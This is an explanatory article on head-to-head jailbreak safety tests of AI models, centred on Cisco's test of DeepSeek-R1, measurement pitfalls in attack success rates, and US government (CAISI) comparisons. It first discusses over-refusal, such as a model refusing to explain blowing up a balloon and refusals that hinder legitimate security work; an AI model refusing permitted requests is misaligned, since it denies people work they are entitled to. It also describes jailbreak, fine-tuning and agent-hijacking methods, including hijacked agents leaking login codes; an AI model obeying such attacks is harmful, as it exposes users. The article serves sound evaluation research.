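# Head-to-head safety tests of rival AI models and whether they push developers to improve

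## How a comparative safety test works

A comparative safety test puts the same harmful requests to several rival AI models and counts how many each model answers. The requests ask for help that developers say their products will not give, such as with building a weapon or breaking into someone's computer. Developers try to prevent such help with safeguards. They train the model to decline, filter what users type and what the model writes back, and ban accounts that misuse it. A reply that declines the request is called a refusal. A jailbreak is a way of wording or framing a request so that the model gives help its safeguards should block.

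Developers test their own models before release, but outsiders now publish rankings too. In early 2025 the networking company Cisco reported that R1, a model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, had blocked none of 50 harmful requests, and the press repeated the figure within days. Depending on what the testers counted, such a result may or may not support readers' usual conclusions that some models are safer than others and that the lowest-ranked developers now have a reason to improve.

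### Who runs the tests, and why

Security companies sell protection against the failures they report. In its post on DeepSeek-R1, Cisco urged businesses to use third-party guardrails and noted that its method resembled the one in its own product, AI Defense. The assessment cost less than $50, a very small amount for the publicity it brought.

Nonprofits and academics more often want a rule or a standard. The research nonprofit FAR.AI published its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) together with its own minimum standard for safeguards. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University study, tested four chatbot products against the categories of harm in a Canadian online-safety bill and concluded that Canada needs legislation like it. Newsrooms get a story from the tests, as when CNN worked with a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, to test ten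 chatbots. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

Governments also have interests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's AI testing body. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* first reports that the Chinese models lag behind American ones, then warns of risks to national security.

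A publisher's interests probably influence its choice of what to test more than its calculations, and they don't by themselves make the numbers wrong. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, campaigners test apps that teenagers use, and Cisco tests models without the filters that a customer might want to add.

### From a request to a score

If a rule said chatbots must never explain how to make lemonade, a tester could check how well one model follows it. The obvious request would be "How do I make lemonade?", but the model's score would still depend on a series of choices.

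The tester first needs a list of requests. Many use *HarmBench* (2024), a public set that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released so that researchers could compare models on the same material. It contains 510 harmful requests, 400 in text alone and the rest with an image, in seven categories that include cybercrime, chemical weapons and copyright. The team summarised four developers' acceptable-use policies and then wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms. Each request counts equally, so reproducing a copyrighted text counts against a model as much as helping with a poison.

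A badly chosen list of requests makes the test's results unreliable. If the lemonade list includes "Who invented lemonade?", a model that answers loses a point even though it has broken no rule. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, which included a plea for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that, of the set's ten requests about political activity, only one would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

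The tester then asks the question plainly or wraps it in a jailbreak. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes three broad classes of jailbreak in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025): role-play, gradual escalation from innocent questions, and automated attacks in which AI systems keep rewording a request until something works. A single-turn test consists of one message. In a multi-turn test, the attacker continues the conversation and adapts to the replies, so a model that refuses the plain lemonade question may still give the recipe in the sixth message of a chat about summer drinks. Conley and Chang ran both kinds of test on 15 closed models for Cisco in *Proprietary Problems* (2026). Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 2.74% of single-turn prompts and 24.68% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. Amazon's Nova Lite did almost 35 percentage points better in the multi-turn test than in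 the single-turn test.

Some testers look for a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a field, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each request. In agent hijacking, the attacker is someone other than the user. AI agents read emails, websites and code for their users, and CAISI defines hijacking as planting malicious instructions in such material to make the agent take harmful actions, such as sending out the user's private data. A model's results on one of these attacks may not predict its results on another.

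The tester then has to decide what to test. Steel and colleagues distinguish the model itself, including any caution it learned in training, from two products that a company builds on it. These are the developer interface, which other companies' software connects to and which usually has the least filtering, and the consumer app, which has the full set of filters and hidden instructions. Our lemonade model might give the recipe through the developer interface but not in the app, where a filter catches the word "lemon".

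Where it could, the McGill team ran the same multi-turn attacks through a company's developer interface and in its app. Attacks on Google's Gemini succeeded in 62% of runs through the interface and 67% in the app, so the app's extra layer added no measurable protection. For ChatGPT, the rate fell from 62% through the interface to 38% in the app, but the app mostly served a smaller model than the one tested through the interface, so the app's filters, the model or both could explain the drop. In Meta's app, only 5% of attacks succeeded. A single setting can matter as much as the choice of product. When Conley and Chang switched on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, its multi-turn score fell by almost 45 points.

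Testers can also run an open-weight model on their own machines, without the developer's filters. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of such a model. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek's models this way. A jailbreak score is a limited measure of an open-weight model's safety. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, CAISI pointed out that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks.

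How testers collect the answers also affects the results. A model's word choice is partly random, and testers control how random with a setting called temperature. Cisco set it to zero so that a repeated prompt would get much the same reply. Reply length matters too. If the tester cuts off each reply after 50 words, the lemonade answer may stop before it gives any quantities. Mazeika and colleagues found that reply length alone could move the scores in earlier work by up to 30%, and fixed it at 512 tokens (word fragments) for HarmBench.

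A grader then decides which answers count as harmful. The grader can be a person, a simple program that looks for phrases like "I can't help", or another AI model. Graders can disagree. Suppose a model is asked how to make lemonade and replies, "I can't help with that. Lemonade is lemon juice, sugar and water." A phrase-matching program would count this as a refusal, although a person would see that it gives the recipe. If the model agrees to help but describes how to make vinegar, the program may count the reply as an answer when a person would not. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate graders on cases like these before choosing one, and many that earlier researchers had used did badly. Cisco combined automatic detection of refusals with human checks.

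Because of these choices, two results labeled HarmBench may share little beyond the list of requests. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard gives models the requests without attacks and uses its own grader, whereas the original evaluation applies attacks to the requests and uses a different grader.

The tester then calculates the attack success rate, which is the share of either harmful requests or attempts that obtain a harmful answer. These two shares can differ widely, and a press release could correctly report either. Suppose the tester forbids the model to give recipes for ten drinks, such as lemonade, and asks for each recipe 20 times. If the model gives five of the recipes once each and never gives the other five, the rate is 2.5% of attempts (5 of 200) but 50% of recipes (5 of 10).

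### One try or a hundred

Persistence widens that gap. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1%, ten attempts succeed at least once about 10% of the time, 100 attempts about 63%, and 392 attempts about 98%.

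The odd number comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues took apart. The inventors of a jailbreaking method had reported 89% success against a version of Meta's Llama 2 and only 31% for a rival method. But they had drawn 392 answers to each request with their own method, picked the most promising one and graded that, while the rival got a single answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues then tried using no jailbreak at all. They put the 160 requests mentioned earlier to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each and with the temperature turned up high, and obtained at least one answer that the grader counted as harmful for 83% of them. The compilers of the list had reported 31% for one try each. (This is the list with the dating-app question, so neither figure says much about danger. The jump is what matters.)

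Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can err in either direction. At temperature zero, sending the same request a hundred times achieves almost nothing more than sending it once, and slight variants of one jailbreak tend to fail together. But an attacker who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed, unless the developer bans the account first.

Requests also differ in difficulty, so putting an average success rate into the formula gives the wrong result. Suppose each try succeeds 2% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. The average is 1%, from which the formula predicts that 100 tries will break about 63% of the requests, but the actual share is about 43%. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) account for this by assuming that p varies across requests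 according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where the exponent α depends on how many requests are nearly unbreakable. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error under two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a naive extrapolation.

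The number of tries can reverse a ranking. Feng and colleagues found that one attack method trailed another against GPT-4.1-mini on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The same could happen when comparing models. Suppose model A always answers five particular requests out of 100 and never the other 95, while model B has a 1% chance of answering any of the 100 on each try. With one try per request, B looks safer, at 1% against 5%. With 100 tries per request, A is still at 5% and B is near 63%. Which model is safer depends on how many times an attacker is willing to try, and a single attack success rate doesn't show this. FAR.AI's leaderboard instead estimates the cost of finding one universal jailbreak.

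### What headlines run together

Journalists often conflate three things: whether a model complies with a direct harmful request, whether it withstands a jailbreak, and whether its developer has good safety policies.

Cisco's test of DeepSeek-R1 used 50 harmful requests from HarmBench and an algorithm that supplied the jailbreaks. Fortune (2025) described the requests themselves as common "jailbreak" prompts. R1 blocked none of them under Cisco's attack, but it handled nearly half of HarmBench requests safely in HELM Safety, which does not use jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists the HELM Safety scores, where 1 is the best possible. On HarmBench requests, GPT-5 scored 0.98, R1 0.47 and xAI's Grok-4 0.40. (The two tests may not have used the same release of R1.) Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), the announcement of the leaderboard,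 also describes HarmBench as a measure of jailbreaking techniques, although the leaderboard uses none.

Some testers score safety in normal use separately from safety under jailbreak attempts, as the industry consortium MLCommons does in its AILuminate benchmark. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, most systems rated "good" or "very good" in normal use, and nearly all of them did worse under attack.

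A safety index combines several indicators of a model's or a company's safety, such as company policy, into one score or grade. These indicators may have little to do with how a model responds when someone asks it for help with a crime. The Future of Life Institute's grades use HELM scores as one indicator. A related measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores developers on how much they disclose, which doesn't require sending their models harmful requests. According to Stanford HAI, IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 edition and xAI scored 14. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an 'F' in Safety From Researchers* turned Cisco's result from one jailbreak test of one model into a school grade, which made it look like an assessment of the model's overall safety.

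### Why refusing everything should not win

A ranking based only on attack success rate doesn't penalize models for refusing harmless requests. A model that refuses to discuss fruit would get a perfect score on the lemonade test, as would a program that answers every message with "no".

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (2023) tests for it with 250 safe prompts that look unsafe. One version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question meaningless. *XSTest* attributes this to oversensitivity to particular words, in this case probably "blow up".

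One might expect over-refusal to be at least the price of safety, so that a model which turns away more harmless questions also turns away more harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, looked for that pattern in 21 open-weight models and found essentially no correlation (r = −0.032). These are four of their models, on a set of borderline questions:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
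|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit the idea of a trade-off between avoiding harmful answers and answering harmless questions. Airavata, an Indian model, does badly at both, but Qwen does well at both, so a developer can apparently reduce harmful answers without refusing harmless requests. These are small models answering mostly plain questions, and the result may not hold for the largest models when users try to get around their safeguards.

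HELM Safety includes XSTest among its five components to check whether models refuse harmless requests, and some commercial rankings also deduct points for over-refusal. Steel and colleagues deliberately left it out. They argue that competition already corrects over-refusal, because a chatbot that refuses too much loses users to one that does not, whereas a developer rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms someone. The GAO similarly says that developers are rewarded mainly for better performance and not for preventing misuse. The argument is reasonable as far as customers go, but a developer that wants to climb a published ranking has an incentive to make its model refuse more. Leaving out over-refusal also makes the McGill team's best result for a consumer app hard to interpret. Meta's app scored 5% because a filter blocks the exchange before the model can answer. The team itself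 calls this method blunt, and the audit did not measure how many harmless questions the filter also blocks.

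## The Cisco test of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek claimed that R1 rivaled OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, at a small fraction of the cost, and training reportedly cost about $6 million. Share prices fell a week after the release. By the end of the month, several security companies had tested R1, and Cisco published its result on January 31.

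### How Cisco ran the test

Singer, Karbasi and colleagues came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a security company that Cisco had bought the year before. They drew 50 requests at random from the 400 text requests in HarmBench and tested six models with an automated attack that reworded each request. They counted the attack on a request as successful if any wording got the model to comply.

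They set the temperature to 0, which they called the most conservative setting. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token i a score z_i, and the temperature T controls how those scores become probabilities:

probability of token i ∝ e^(z_i / T).

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and at temperature 1 it picks "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the likelier word even more likely, and at temperature 0 the model always picks "Sorry". Testing at temperature 0 can therefore miss failures that happen only some of the time at higher temperatures.

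The same six researchers described the attack four days later in a paper, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). The paper also used 50 HarmBench requests and reported the same rates as Cisco for five of the six models, so it and Cisco's post probably describe mostly the same runs. In the paper, the attack could try up to 240 wordings of each request. If Cisco used the same settings, R1's 100% means that at least one of those wordings worked for each request. It doesn't mean that R1 complied with everything. On SimpleSafetyTests, another set of harmful requests, R1 scored 0.98 out of 1 in the HELM results that the Future of Life Institute lists.

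Sabbaghi and colleagues also tried sending only the most promising wording. The success rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fell from 96% to between 34% and 56%, depending on how they had prepared the attack. Against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fell from 36% to between 2% and 4%. They lacked the time and resources to run this version on R1, so their work doesn't show how R1 compares with its rivals when an attacker gets one try.

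### What 50 requests can show

Cisco presented the six rates in a chart. Each request is worth two percentage points, so the counts are easy to recover:

| Model | Requests broken, of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 87–99% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
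| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 16–40% |

The interval is the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well, where the true rate is what the team would have found with a very large number of similar requests. The textbook margin of error is no use for R1, because it shrinks to zero when every attack succeeds. Wilson's method avoids this. For a share s observed in n requests, with z = 1.96, the interval is

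[s + z²/2n ± z √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If the attack's true success rate against R1 were p, it would succeed on all 50 requests with probability p^50, which gives a direct check on R1's interval. At p = 90%, that probability is about 0.5%, so a true rate that low is hard to believe. At p = 96%, Llama's score, it is 13%, so a model as weak as Llama appeared to be would fail all 50 about one time in eight.

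Comparing the models request by request gives a similar result. If R1 and Llama received the same 50 requests, they differed on only two, which Llama blocked and R1 did not. If the two models were equally weak, there would be a 1 in 4 chance that both differences favored Llama, so this is very weak evidence that R1 is worse. GPT-4o blocked seven requests that R1 answered. The chance of all seven favoring GPT-4o would be 1 in 128 if those models were equally weak, so R1 was probably somewhat weaker than GPT-4o under this attack. o1-preview, an early version of o1, blocked 37, which chance can't plausibly explain.

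So the test separates R1 from o1-preview but not from Llama. It doesn't separate o1-preview from Claude either, since their intervals overlap heavily.

The test doesn't show that R1 and Llama were equally safe, though. An attack that nearly always works is a poor way to rank weak models. If it usually succeeded on the third wording against R1 and on the two-hundredth against Llama, both models would still have attack success rates close to 100%.

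### Two scores for o1-preview

The intervals only account for luck in drawing the requests. The choice of attack can matter far more: Sabbaghi and colleagues' success rate against GPT-4o ran from 28% to 94% depending on the attack. (HarmBench may also make every model look too safe. Conley and Chang argued in Cisco's 2026 report that such single-turn benchmarks understate the risk from persistent attackers.)

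Cisco's January 31 post reported 26% for o1-preview, but the February 4 paper reported 56%. The interval for 28 broken requests out of 50 is about 42% to 69%, which doesn't overlap with the interval for the earlier result, so random sampling probably doesn't explain the difference. The cause is unclear. According to the paper, the team could not set o1's temperature to 0 at the time, although the post describes temperature 0 as the setting for the models it tested. The replies therefore varied, and so did the decisions of OpenAI's content filter. When the filter blocked a prompt, the team repeated it up to three times before accepting the refusal. The team may also have used different versions of the attack for the two results, since the versions in the paper broke from 6% to 56% of requests.

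R1 did worse than o1-preview whichever of the two figures for o1-preview is correct. But Cisco had written that o1 blocks a majority of attacks, which would be wrong if 56% of them succeeded. Claude, with 36% of attacks succeeding, would then be the most robust of the six models.

### What the press reported

Several outlets misreported one test with 50 requests as 50 failed tests. In *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, Dyos (2025) told Fortune's readers that R1 had failed "every single test". The five rival models had an average attack success rate of 62%, but the article gave only the lowest, o1-preview's 26%. A reader could easily have concluded that R1 was about four times as easy to break as American models in general.

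News coverage left out Llama's score more often than any other model's. Capacity's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave the two lowest rates, those of o1 and Claude, in its text. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* named all six models but gave only a range, 36% to 96%, for the four between R1 and o1. Gizmodo mentioned Llama's 96% in passing, under its headline about an "F".

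In Futurism's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, Tangermann wrote near the end that Llama had "flunked almost as badly". He credited WIRED with spotting Cisco's post first and repeated what Alex Polyakov, head of the security firm Adversa AI, had told WIRED, that every model can be broken with enough effort. CX Today was clearer than most, telling readers that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

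Cisco encouraged the simpler version in its own post. It contrasted R1 with "other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance", which was a generous description of Llama, since it blocked only two of 50 requests. The text of the post used o1 as its example of a better model, and Llama's result appeared only in the chart. One reader commented under the post that Llama and GPT-4o didn't do much better than R1.

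Singling out o1 made sense because R1 and o1-preview were the only two reasoning models in the test, and DeepSeek itself was presenting R1 as a rival to o1. For someone choosing between those two, o1 is the right comparison. But a company that wanted an open-weight model to run on its own machines couldn't choose o1. It could choose Llama, and the test offered almost no guidance on whether to pick Llama or R1. The coverage that quoted only o1's score didn't explain why o1 was the comparison or mention Llama as an alternative.

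### Did cheap training make R1 weak?

Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named three methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers; chain-of-thought self-evaluation, in which the model checks its own written steps; and distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one.

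Distillation is an odd item on that list, since it is very unlikely to have weakened the large model. Cisco itself says DeepSeek used distillation to make smaller models from the large one.

The test could not have isolated a cause, because the six models differed in developer, training and filters. The scores also fit the theory badly. Llama and GPT-4o came from much richer companies and did almost as badly as R1, while o1-preview, also a reasoning model, did best.

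Comparing two models from the same developer is more informative. DeepSeek-V3 is the same size as R1 but lacks its reasoning training. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, tested both on 35 sets of attack prompts. On average, the attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time against R1 and 39.1% against V3, so R1 was slightly more robust.

The average combines very different results on individual attacks. Prompts that try to make a model write malicious web code never worked on R1 but worked on V3 37.2% of the time. An older automated attack, developed by some of the researchers behind Cisco's test, succeeded 81.5% of the time against R1 and 3.7% against V3. (These percentages match 22 and 1 out of 27 attempts, which is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be luck.) Of two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the reasoning model was also more vulnerable to this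 attack, at 81.5% compared with 40.7%. In the Llama family, the reasoning model, which NVIDIA had built on Llama, was less vulnerable than Meta's own model, at 25.9% compared with 48.1%.

V3, which came from the same low-cost developer as R1, resisted this attack almost completely. Reasoning training therefore seems a more likely cause of R1's weakness than low cost, at least for automated attacks like Cisco's. However, NVIDIA's model and o1-preview suggest that a developer can train a model to reason without this weakness.

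A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek did little safety training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, reported some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. The researchers were not surprised that R1 answered many unsafe prompts, because it had not had extensive safety training. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* adds that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1. A reader who commented on Cisco's post pointed out that putting little emphasis on safety is different from using a method that degrades it. Skipping safety training saves money, so Cisco may have been right that R1's low price had something to do with its weakness. In that case, the remedy would be more safety training, and DeepSeek could keep its cheaper methods.

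### Other early tests

Before Cisco, the threat-intelligence firm Kela had reported that R1 was easy to jailbreak and called it "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2025). Kela's researchers used role-play and other methods, and described the kinds of harmful material they obtained.

Enkrypt AI (2025), another seller of AI security, announced on the same day as Cisco that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful content. Its automated tests compared R1 with o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The multiple is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, but R1's rate can't exceed 100%, so o1's can't have exceeded about 9%. In Cisco's test, o1-preview's rate was 26%, and R1's was less than four times as high. The two companies evidently measured different things or used attacks of different strength.

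The choice of rival also affects Enkrypt's other multiples. The summary of Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) described R1 as three times as biased as Claude 3 Opus, four times as toxic as GPT-4o and four times as likely as o1 to write insecure code. Further down, the report put R1's bias at about the same level as that of GPT-4o and o1, so the threefold gap reflected Claude's unusually low bias. TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* also presented Enkrypt's main figure, which compared R1 with one model, as a comparison with other chatbots in general.

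Another security company, Qualys, tested a distilled version of R1 and reported the results in *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025). DeepSeek had made this model by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's output, and it has 8 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion in the full R1. Qualys ran 885 attacks using 18 types of jailbreak, and 58% succeeded. It also asked 891 questions in 16 categories, without jailbreaks, and an AI grader failed 61% of the answers. Those categories included factual inconsistency and unauthorized legal advice as well as violence and self-harm, so the 61% isn't a rate of dangerous answers. Qualys made many more attempts than Cisco, so its figures are more precise, but they describe the distilled model rather than the full R1, and Qualys tested no rival for comparison.

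Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried three known jailbreak techniques, including gradual escalation over several messages. It checked whether they would elicit help with cybercrime such as phishing and data theft. The test demonstrated what an attacker might obtain and did not rank models, so its results cannot sensibly be compared with Cisco's percentages.

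A university comparison found by far the lowest rate. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, used an automated tool to test a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 against a beta version of OpenAI's o3-mini. They judged 12% of the DeepSeek model's answers unsafe, compared with 1.2% of o3-mini's.

Models called DeepSeek-R1 failed 12%, 58% or 100% of the time, depending on the test. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in the model version and the strength of the attack. R1 did worse than OpenAI's reasoning model in every test that included one, so that part of Cisco's result looks solid. None of these tests settles whether R1 was worse than Llama.

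### FAR.AI removes the rivals' safeguards

On February 3, three days after Cisco's post, FAR.AI reported that an attacker could also strip the safeguards from R1's American rivals. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) did not mention Cisco, but its result makes it harder to see R1 as one unsafe model among safer ones.

Murphy and colleagues looked at attackers who can retrain a model as well as send it messages. Developers sell this retraining to ordinary customers as fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies examples and the developer trains a copy of the model on them. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered for fine-tuning, and the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. Their grader scored harmfulness by whether a model refused and how specific and convincing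 its help was. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every request, and the highest harmfulness score was Gemini's 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused.

R1 was not unusually weak on this measure. That doesn't refute Cisco's findings, because fine-tuning takes more effort than sending a prompt, and a company that keeps its model on its own servers can also screen the training examples, filter the answers and ban the customer. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple output filter would have stopped their attacks on the three closed models, and complained that developers barely seemed to be trying. Such defenses can't protect an open-weight model like R1, so the American companies could have fixed the problem more easily, but at the time they hadn't.

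The team also tried about a dozen ordinary jailbreaks, this time including the full-size R1. They found R1 "somewhat less robust" than the others, a much milder verdict than Cisco's. The gaps between models varied a lot by jailbreak, and R1 stood out most on non-violent crimes such as fraud.

They also noticed that the attacking program sometimes reworded a harmful request into a harmless one, and the grader still counted the answer as harmful. This error can inflate the score of any automated attack. Sabbaghi and colleagues checked their successes by hand, which makes their 100% more credible than an automated count would be.

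### DeepSeek's response

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment, Dyos reported on February 2. Around the same time, it did fix a separate flaw after researchers reported it to the company, according to SecurityWeek. The flaw had let them extract the chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its behavior.

In a later safety section of its technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company acknowledged that R1 lagged well behind other models on HarmBench and did poorly on questions about intellectual property. This may explain part of R1's score when testers ask the questions plainly. It can't explain Cisco's result, because the attack also succeeded on every request about cybercrime and misinformation. Jailbreaks remained a problem for later DeepSeek models. In *Security Stress Test*, Pelrine reported success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro,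 using methods that included a public jailbreak written for its predecessor.

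## US government comparisons of Chinese and American models

The US government also tested DeepSeek-R1 soon after its release but published nothing for eight months. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI, the government's AI testing body, had results within a week. The results then stayed inside the government while the leadership of the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, hesitated over them. CAISI published its first comparison of Chinese and American models on September 30, 2025.

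CAISI compares models by country because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to study the most advanced Chinese models and publish what it finds. According to NIST, CAISI must also assess how capable American and "adversary" systems are, how widely people use foreign AI, and whether an adversary's AI brings security flaws or foreign influence. CAISI is also the AI industry's main government contact for testing, and it must help secure American leadership in AI.

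### The first report on DeepSeek

CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, an update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured ability and cost, but CAISI also tested how well the models resisted jailbreaks and agent hijacking.

When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. According to Just Security, another complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, from hijacking webcams to running romance frauds. TechRepublic gives a range of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. Its 95% differs slightly from NIST's 94%, perhaps because of a different way of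 averaging. The gap between the DeepSeek and American models is too wide to be explained by chance in the choice of requests, which could explain the difference between R1 and Llama in Cisco's test.

CAISI had earlier studied agent hijacking with AgentDojo, an open-source framework in which an agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or chat workspace. In the 2025 report, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as agents built on the leading American models.

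In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. For one of the results behind the multiple, TechRepublic reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

Release dates can't explain the whole gap between R1 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1, which could make the comparison unfair, but DeepSeek released V3.1 in the same month as GPT-5, and V3.1 was less secure than the older R1-0528.

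### Which reports tested safeguards

By August 2026 CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models, and only two of them included dedicated tests of safeguards.

| Published | Chinese model | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Agent hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | No | No |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | No |
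| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Only refusals during hacking tests | No |

Kimi K2 Thinking is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI tested its abilities, adoption and political censorship. To measure censorship, CAISI counted how many Chinese Communist Party talking points the model's answers agreed with. Kimi agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but only 7% in English. CAISI warned that these scores were not comparable with those in the first report because it had since expanded the set of questions. The Kimi result doesn't support the claim in Just Security's article that CAISI found such alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Chinese.

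CAISI (2026) reported only on the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The report did not address whether DeepSeek had fixed the weaknesses of 2025. CAISI partly addressed this in July, when it used V4 as a comparison in its tests of another company's model.

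### GLM-5.2's mixed results

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards in more detail than any other report in the series and is also the most favorable to a Chinese developer.

CAISI wrote 30 single-turn hacking requests, each stating a malicious or unauthorized purpose. It gave each model the requests as written, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker often got less help with one than without.

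Picking the best of 30 jailbreaks can exaggerate a model's weakness. Suppose a model complies with 10% of requests whichever jailbreak the tester uses. On 30 requests, a typical jailbreak would work three times, but some would do better by luck. If the jailbreaks succeed or fail independently, the best of the 30 has about a 90% chance of working at least six times, or double the true rate. A tester can avoid this by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and scoring it on another. CAISI did this in its hijacking test but doesn't report doing so for jailbreaks. If it used the same requests for both steps, every model's score is somewhat too high, which makes GLM-5.2's low score more impressive.

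GLM-5.2 also resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI planted in emails, calendar events and documents, with four different aims. These attacks are a fairly weak test, since a developer can find them online and train against them. CAISI therefore also ran a program that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one aim and one way of planting the attack, which may be why CAISI called GLM-5.2 only "potentially more robust" than its Chinese rivals.

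The results were worse when CAISI didn't state a harmful purpose. It gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, with up to 300 turns for each, and the model never refused. GLM-5.2 apparently responds more to a stated intention than to the task itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark.

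Security professionals do this kind of work too, so some of Claude's refusals probably hinder honest users. None of the safeguard tests CAISI describes measures how often models refuse legitimate requests.

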